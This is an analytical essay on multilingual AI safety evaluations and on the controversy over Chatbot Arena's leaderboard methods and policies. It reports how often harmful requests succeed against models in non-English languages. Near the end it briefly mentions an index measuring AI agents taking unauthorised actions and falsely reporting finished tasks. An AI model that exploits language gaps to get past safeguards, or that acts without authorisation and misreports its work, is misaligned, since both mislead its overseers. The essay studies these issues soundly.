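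The team also trained six models, each on safety and general data in one language, and merged them with TIES. The merged model reduced harm by up to a further 6.6% and raised the win rate by up to 3.8 points compared with one model trained on all six languages together. Merging only the English, French and Spanish models improved safety by about 2 more points and general performance by about 6, which suggests that the languages interfere with one another as their number grows.

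### Global MMLU

Translation causes problems in tests of knowledge as well as safety. MMLU is a widely used multiple-choice exam with about 14,000 English questions in 57 subjects. Developers often machine-translate it to test models in other languages, but a translated version, in Yoruba for example, still includes questions about US law.

In *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) measured how common this is. They took 50 questions from each subject, 2,850 in all, and had at least three people review each one. Reviewers tagged a question if answering it correctly required knowledge of a culture, a region or an English dialect. A question counted as culturally sensitive if at least half of its reviewers applied the same tag, and as culturally agnostic otherwise.

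By this definition, 28% of the questions were culturally sensitive. Western culture accounted for 86.5% of those tagged with a culture, and North America and Europe accounted for 84.9% of those tagged with a region. Every question in the Moral Scenarios subject counted as sensitive because its instructions refer to moral standards in the US.

The team then released the full exam in 42 languages, including English. Professionals translated or corrected the questions in 14 languages, volunteers corrected some of the questions in 11, and the other 16 rely on machine translation. The labels carry over from English, so users can score the two kinds of question separately.

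Singh and colleagues ranked 14 models on the whole labelled sample, then separately on the culturally agnostic and culturally sensitive questions. Compared with the whole-sample ranking, an average of 3.4 models per language changed place on the agnostic questions, by a total of 3.7 places. On the sensitive questions, an average of 5.7 models changed place, by a total of 7.3 places. They conclude that cultural knowledge distorts rankings.

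That conclusion is plausible, but the comparison exaggerates the effect. The agnostic questions make up 72% of the sample, so a ranking based on them will resemble the overall one. The two sets of questions also cover different subjects. Humanities account for 56% of the sensitive questions and 10% of the agnostic ones, while science and mathematics account for 3% and 45%. A model that is good at history and weak at physics would rise in the ranking on the sensitive questions even if culture made no difference. Cohere's own Aya Expanse and Command R models tended to rise on those questions.

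The culturally sensitive questions in Global MMLU mostly test knowledge of the United States, so a high score in Turkish, for example, shows little about whether a model knows about Turkey. Global MMLU is therefore more useful for finding the bias in MMLU than for measuring local knowledge.

### The research gap and policy proposals

In *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) asked how much safety research covers languages other than English. They collected nearly 300 papers published from 2020 to 2024 at conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics. All had "safe" or "safety" in their abstracts, and the researchers discarded the 28% that were about something else. In 2024, 118 papers studied only English and 35 studied any other language. Chinese, the second most studied language, appeared about a tenth as often as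 English. Half of the English-only papers did not name the language they studied.

The paper describes the gap as growing. It did grow in number of papers, but the share that covered a language other than English hardly changed between 2023 and 2024, at about 23%. The paper's search would also have missed work that used words such as "toxicity" instead of "safety".

They recommend reporting a model's worst language along with its average, and illustrate this with another team's harmlessness scores. Vicuna, an open chatbot, averaged 69.3 out of 100 across eight or more languages but scored 18.4 in Bengali. ChatGPT had a higher average than Google's PaLM-2 but a lower worst score, 62.6 against 70.1. The French results in *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* also support this practice.

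Ermiş also co-wrote two papers for policymakers. One, *Translating Safety* (Peppin, Fadaee and colleagues, 2024), recommends covering several languages and cultures at every stage of training, reporting which languages a model covers, and hiring annotators who know those languages and cultures. It also argues that adding languages can make a model safer for everyone, though the interference in the merging experiments suggests that this does not happen automatically.

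In *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety*, Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues (2025) also ask for public money, including long-term funding for annotation in endangered languages and access to computing power for researchers who lack it. They describe a vicious cycle in which developers increasingly train and judge models using other models, which work worst in the languages that most need improvement. Human data, which is hard to replace, is also hard to collect. In one Cohere project, 35 volunteers were contributing in Burmese until civil war forced them to withdraw.

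### Evidence from 2026

Recent studies still find a safety gap between English and other languages, but its size depends heavily on the model and the language. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from 2024, on 75 harmful requests. The model gave no unsafe answers in English, but 35 of its 375 answers (9.3%) in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog were unsafe. Software translated the requests and labelled the answers, so the exact rates are uncertain.

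Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, found a far larger gap in Qwen-3-8B, where harmful requests succeeded 95% of the time in Swahili and about 13% in Arabic. They also tried fine-tuning and DPO, with training in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali. Across the ten languages tested, the average success rate fell only from 21.7% to 17.1% with fine-tuning and to 19.5% with DPO.

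These averages look much worse than the halving reported in 2024, but the older result holds up fairly well in languages included in the training data. Fine-tuning cut successful attacks by 70% in Arabic and 60% in Bengali, and again improved safety more than DPO did. The improvement did not transfer to some of the other languages. In Swahili, about 95% of attacks still succeeded, and in Javanese the share rose from 20% to 36% with fine-tuning. The 2024 study could not have detected this, because it trained on every language it tested.

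Qin and colleagues propose a method that needs no example answers. One copy of the model receives a request in English and another language, such as Javanese, with instructions to reason in English before answering in Javanese. A second copy receives only the Javanese and learns to imitate the first. They report that this beat fine-tuning and DPO and helped in languages left out of training.

Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safety training. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small models on harmless examples in nine languages. After training in Portuguese, one Gemma model complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before. When that model was trained in languages other than English, its compliance in English generally fell, so a developer who checked only English would have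 missed the problem. But before fine-tuning, the models usually complied less often in other languages than in English, so English is not always the safest language. Because the models are small, some of this difference may reflect an inability to give a useful answer.

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) also developed the idea of local harm in *BABELSAFE*, a test for safety filters based on 17 regulatory documents. They wrote the rules and examples directly in each language instead of translating them. Relying on regulations rather than an annotator's opinion makes the definition of local harm firmer but narrower, since an insult can be cruel without breaking any AI regulation. The 13 language settings include Turkish and Canadian French but not Swahili, Bengali or Javanese.

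The studies by Gaikwad, Qin and Hawkins all used open models with at most 8 billion parameters. They show that the problem persists in models people can download and adapt, but not how large the gap is in the leading commercial systems of 2026.

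## The dispute over Chatbot Arena's rankings, 2025–2026

*The Leaderboard Illusion*, which appeared in April 2025, criticises the website Chatbot Arena. A visitor to the site types a prompt, receives answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Its operator, then called LMArena and now Arena, uses the votes from these "battles" to rank models on a leaderboard, which AI companies cite when they release a model.

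### How votes become scores

Chatbot Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each model $i$ a single strength $\beta_i$. The probability that voters prefer model $i$ to model $j$ is

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\beta_j - \beta_i}}.$$

Arena chooses the strengths that make the recorded votes most likely, then rescales them:

$$\text{Arena score} = 1000 + \frac{400}{\ln 10}\,\hat\beta.$$

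On this scale, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of battles, as with the Elo ratings in *Elo Uncovered*. Suppose chatbot A beats chatbot B in 64 of 100 battles, and B beats chatbot C in 64 of 100. A then leads B by 100 points and C by 200, so the model predicts that A would beat C about 76% of the time, even if A and C have never been compared directly.

Such predictions assume that each published score comes from a representative set of votes and that a model's strength relative to the others does not change with the prompts people write. The paper questions both assumptions.

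### How the study began

Singh, Nan and colleagues say in their conference slides that they noticed two problems when they submitted their own models. Chatbot Arena showed some models far more often than others, and it let companies test unreleased models privately. In a sample they later collected, Cohere's two Aya Expanse models never appeared in more than about 4% of a day's battles. The highest figure for a Google or OpenAI model was 34%.

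The authors combined several data sets covering 2 million battles, 243 models and 42 developers. Some authors worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, so they had an interest in the outcome. Others came from universities and the research institute AI2. Arena also had an interest, since it was defending its main product.

### Private testing

A private variant is an unreleased version of a model that a company tests on Chatbot Arena under an alias. To find these variants, the researchers collected 5,864 battles between January and March 2025 and asked the models who they were. Chatbot Arena discards votes from conversations in which a model reveals its identity, so their questions should not have affected the scores.

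The researchers attributed 27 private variants to Meta, ten to Google, seven to Amazon, one each to xAI and Reka, and none to academic labs. A model's description of itself is imperfect evidence of who made it. Some of Arena's own experimental systems identified themselves as ChatGPT, and the researchers had to correct for this.

The Llama 4 model that Meta entered on the leaderboard was a version customised to appeal to human voters. Arena said Meta should have made this clearer, in a statement quoted in April 2025 by Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI. Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles, added the downloadable version to the site and promised to tighten its rules. Later in April, Willison wrote that people were using Arena's scores to evaluate billions of dollars of investment.

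Testing many variants can raise a score even when none of them is better than the others. Suppose a company submits ten identical copies of a model, and chance in the votes gives their scores a standard deviation of 10 points. If the company publishes only the highest score, that score will on average be about 15 points above the model's true score.

The two sides disagreed widely about the size of this effect. The revised paper gives two figures from its simulations, about 100 points for ten variants in a summary and about 50 for 20 variants in the main text. Arena replied that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores. Arena's own estimate was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

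Most of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about whether the variants are identical. According to the paper's appendix, chance alone gives a score based on 3,000 votes a standard deviation of 6.3 points. The best of 50 identical models would then gain about 14 points on average, close to Arena's figure (the appendix uses a rougher formula and gets 17.7). A 50-point gain from 20 variants would require a standard deviation of about 27 points, and a 100-point gain from ten would require about 65. Nearly all of that spread would have to come from real differences between the variants. The authors reasonably point out that real variants differ, but they had little evidence of how much.

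New votes gradually correct a score that was inflated by luck. If the 3,000 votes that produced a lucky 11-point gain stay in the calculation, the gain falls to about 5.5 points after another 3,000 votes and keeps shrinking as more come in. New votes don't remove the advantage of a variant that voters really prefer, and Arena argues that they shouldn't, because a good benchmark helps developers find their best model.

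The paper calls this lasting advantage a bias too. That seems too strong, because the score is accurate for the model the company releases. But the score is a poor guide to which company makes better models if one company tested 27 variants and the other tested one. In the paper's simulation, a company with weaker models on average overtook a stronger competitor by testing more variants. A variant chosen to please Arena's voters may also be no better for anyone else.

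The authors also tried this on the real leaderboard. They submitted two identical copies of Aya Vision 8B, a Cohere model that handles images. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Arena replied, correctly, that the confidence intervals overlapped and the gap was ordinary noise. With margins of about 20 points on each score, two identical models will often differ by that much. But a company could exploit this noise by publishing only the higher score.

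Two different versions of Aya Vision 32B scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. Their intervals overlap too, so the test can't show how much of the 38-point gap was real.

Arena also denied favouring large companies. It said that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit as many variants as its capacity allowed, and that it had tested nine for Cohere since January 2025. According to the paper, Cohere had never submitted a private variant before the study. Arena promised to state explicitly that everyone could test multiple variants, which suggests that developers could easily have missed this before.

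### Who receives the data

In each battle, Arena sends a user's prompt to two models. A company that runs its own model sees every prompt the model receives, and so learns what Arena's users ask about. A developer whose model runs on someone else's servers could request only 20% of the data from the model's battles.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%. It put the share for all proprietary models at 61.4%, leaving 38.6% for open models, whose weights anyone can download. Arena's own figure for open models was close to this, at 40.9%.

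The two sides' figures first seemed far apart because they covered different sets of models. Arena was answering a claim that open-source models accounted for 8.8%. That figure covered only models with fully open licences, such as Apache 2.0 and MIT. Arena's figure also included open-weight models such as Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, which people can download but whose licences restrict how they use them.

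Some of the imbalance was deliberate. Arena said it showed the best models more often to improve the site for users, and that the largest companies often had several of the best models. The 34% figures exaggerate the usual difference because they are peaks from single days on which the researchers had collected only 100 to 152 battles. Whatever the reason for the imbalance, companies whose models appeared in more battles received more prompts.

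### Does Arena data help a model win?

Past prompts are useful for training because many of them recur. Of the prompts sent to Cohere's models in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025.

To test how much this could help, the authors fine-tuned three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model, changing only the share of training examples that came from Arena battles. They used GPT-4o to judge each copy's answers against those of Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users. They also tested each copy on the original MMLU exam.

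| Training examples from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112% in relative terms, while MMLU scores did not improve. The authors concluded that Arena data encourages overfitting, where a model does well on one test without getting better in general.

Arena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed test with no human votes, so the result doesn't show a 112% gain on the live leaderboard. The authors defend using ArenaHard because its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Chatbot Arena's. But a test can rank ordinary models correctly and still overrate one trained on similar prompts. The NeurIPS abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion* now says that the gain was on ArenaHard.

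The MMLU result is also weak evidence of overfitting. MMLU measures factual knowledge, and examples of good chat answers probably wouldn't add much of that. The Arena data may simply have made the model a better chat assistant. A stronger test would have had people judge the three copies' answers to open-ended questions from a different source.

### Retired models

Chatbot Arena can't collect votes on every model forever, so it retires some. Its published code listed only 47 models as retired, but 205 of the 243 public models averaged ten battles or fewer between early March and late April 2025. The paper says that Arena had "silently deprecated" all 205.

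That appears to be an overcount. The paper's breakdown by licence gives these shares:

| Licence | Officially retired | Silently retired | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary | 30% | 50% | 80% |
| Open-weight | 2.4% | 86.6% | 89% |
| Open-source | 0% | 87.8% | 87.8% |

These percentages add up to 205 models only if the total includes about 38 that were officially retired, which leaves about 167 that Arena dropped without notice. The totals differ modestly between licences, but proprietary models were much more likely to be on the official list of retired models.

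The authors also worried about how retiring models affects the rankings of those that remain. They simulated four models, A to D, and two kinds of prompt. B beats D 90% of the time on the first kind but only 20% on the second. The first 1,000 battles used mostly the first kind of prompt, and the next 1,000 mostly the second. When D was retired halfway through, it could not make up its early losses. A and D finished lower than when all four models stayed, and B and C finished higher.

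The share of Chatbot Arena prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025, so an old score may underrate a model that is good at Russian, for example. But the simulation used unusually large reversals. It shows that retirement can distort a ranking, but not how much it has distorted the real one.

A second simulation showed that scores also become unreliable when too few battles connect different groups of models. The authors did not show that this had happened on Chatbot Arena.

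*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) uses Chatbot Arena votes to argue that people's standards have risen, so voters may change as well as prompts.

### What Arena changed

Arena's policy as of late October 2026, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, adopts none of the paper's five recommendations in full.

| Recommendation | Arena's policy in October 2026 |
|---|---|
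| Don't let developers withhold the scores of variants they have tested | Not adopted: results for private variants go only to the developer, which can withdraw a variant |
| Set a public limit on private variants for each developer | Not adopted: developers can test several, subject to Arena's capacity |
| Retire models by clear rules, in proportion across the three licence groups | Partly adopted: a public list names retired models, but Arena keeps wide discretion over which to retire |
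| Choose battles to reduce uncertainty in the scores | Partly adopted: public models usually have equal chances of appearing, but Arena can adjust them |
| Publish all tests, retirements and sampling rates | Partly adopted: retirements and changes of method are public, but private tests are not |

In September 2025, Arena began to label a model's score "preliminary" if the votes came from private testing, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. The label stays until enough new votes arrive after release. This is a sensible remedy for lucky scores, though readers still can't see how many variants a company tried.

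The policy also addresses the problem that the Llama 4 episode exposed. A developer that wants a public score before release must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. If the released model differs, Arena removes the score. Once a test of an already public model has begun, the developer can't stop it.

The policy guarantees that at least 20% of battles will be between public models only, so up to 80% could still include a private variant.

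In July 2025 Arena began giving less weight to battles between models that appear often, so that those models don't dominate the calculation. According to Arena's policy, this keeps scores unbiased however it chooses the battles. That can't be true for a retired model if prompts change, because reweighting old votes doesn't show how the model would handle new prompts. Also in July, Arena strengthened its filter for repeated prompts, which removes about 10% of votes. This should reduce the benefit of training on common questions.

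Arena seems to have become less open with its data. In an earlier version of its policy, *Chatbot Arena Policy*, LMArena promised to publish all the votes behind the public leaderboard from July 2025. In the version in force by April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena promised to publish only a fraction of the data collected, and the October policy contains the same promise.

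The authors also revised their paper. It now reports the confidence intervals that Arena said were missing from the original, and it calculates the gain from identical variants separately. The NeurIPS abstract no longer names Meta, Google or OpenAI, but it still says that private testing biases the scores.

### Later research

Bradley-Terry scores have weaknesses that better policies wouldn't remove. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) examined 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes and found that votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as the scores predicted. They attribute this to people judging nearly identical answers on the few details that differ. A company using the scores to compare its new model with its old one could therefore underestimate how strongly users prefer one to the other. Correcting for this hardly changed the order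 of the leaderboard, so the problem affects predictions for particular pairs of models more than the ranking.

*Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) argues that even an impartial leaderboard can be manipulated if it uses the Bradley-Terry model. On this view, the changes proposed in *The Leaderboard Illusion* would make the competition fairer without making the scores secure.

In May 2026 Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had converted into battles. Arena itself found two further biases in these votes. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and a model had an advantage if a model from the same company had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena now estimates both effects and removes them from the scores.

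### Arena as a business

Arena began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and now sells evaluations to some of the companies it ranks. Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that Arena's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June 2026. In October the company raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, up from $1.7 billion in January, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

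Selling to AI developers gives Arena a reason to keep them happy and makes its decision not to publish private tests harder to defend. But that incentive isn't evidence that customers receive better scores.

With the funding, Arena launched the Alignment Index, a ranking that bears more directly on safety. According to the Arena changelog, the index uses real sessions to measure how often AI agents take unauthorised actions, attribute things to the wrong source or falsely report that they have finished a task. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), said several OpenAI models were near the top of the preliminary ranking, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 sixth and Claude Fable ninth.

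Arena's newer rankings of agents depend less on votes. Since October 2026, Arena has used a judge model to decide whether an agent's commands failed. This is a narrower task than choosing the better of two answers, but Arena now has to show that its own judge agrees with people, the same evidence it had asked for in the case of the ArenaHard experiment.
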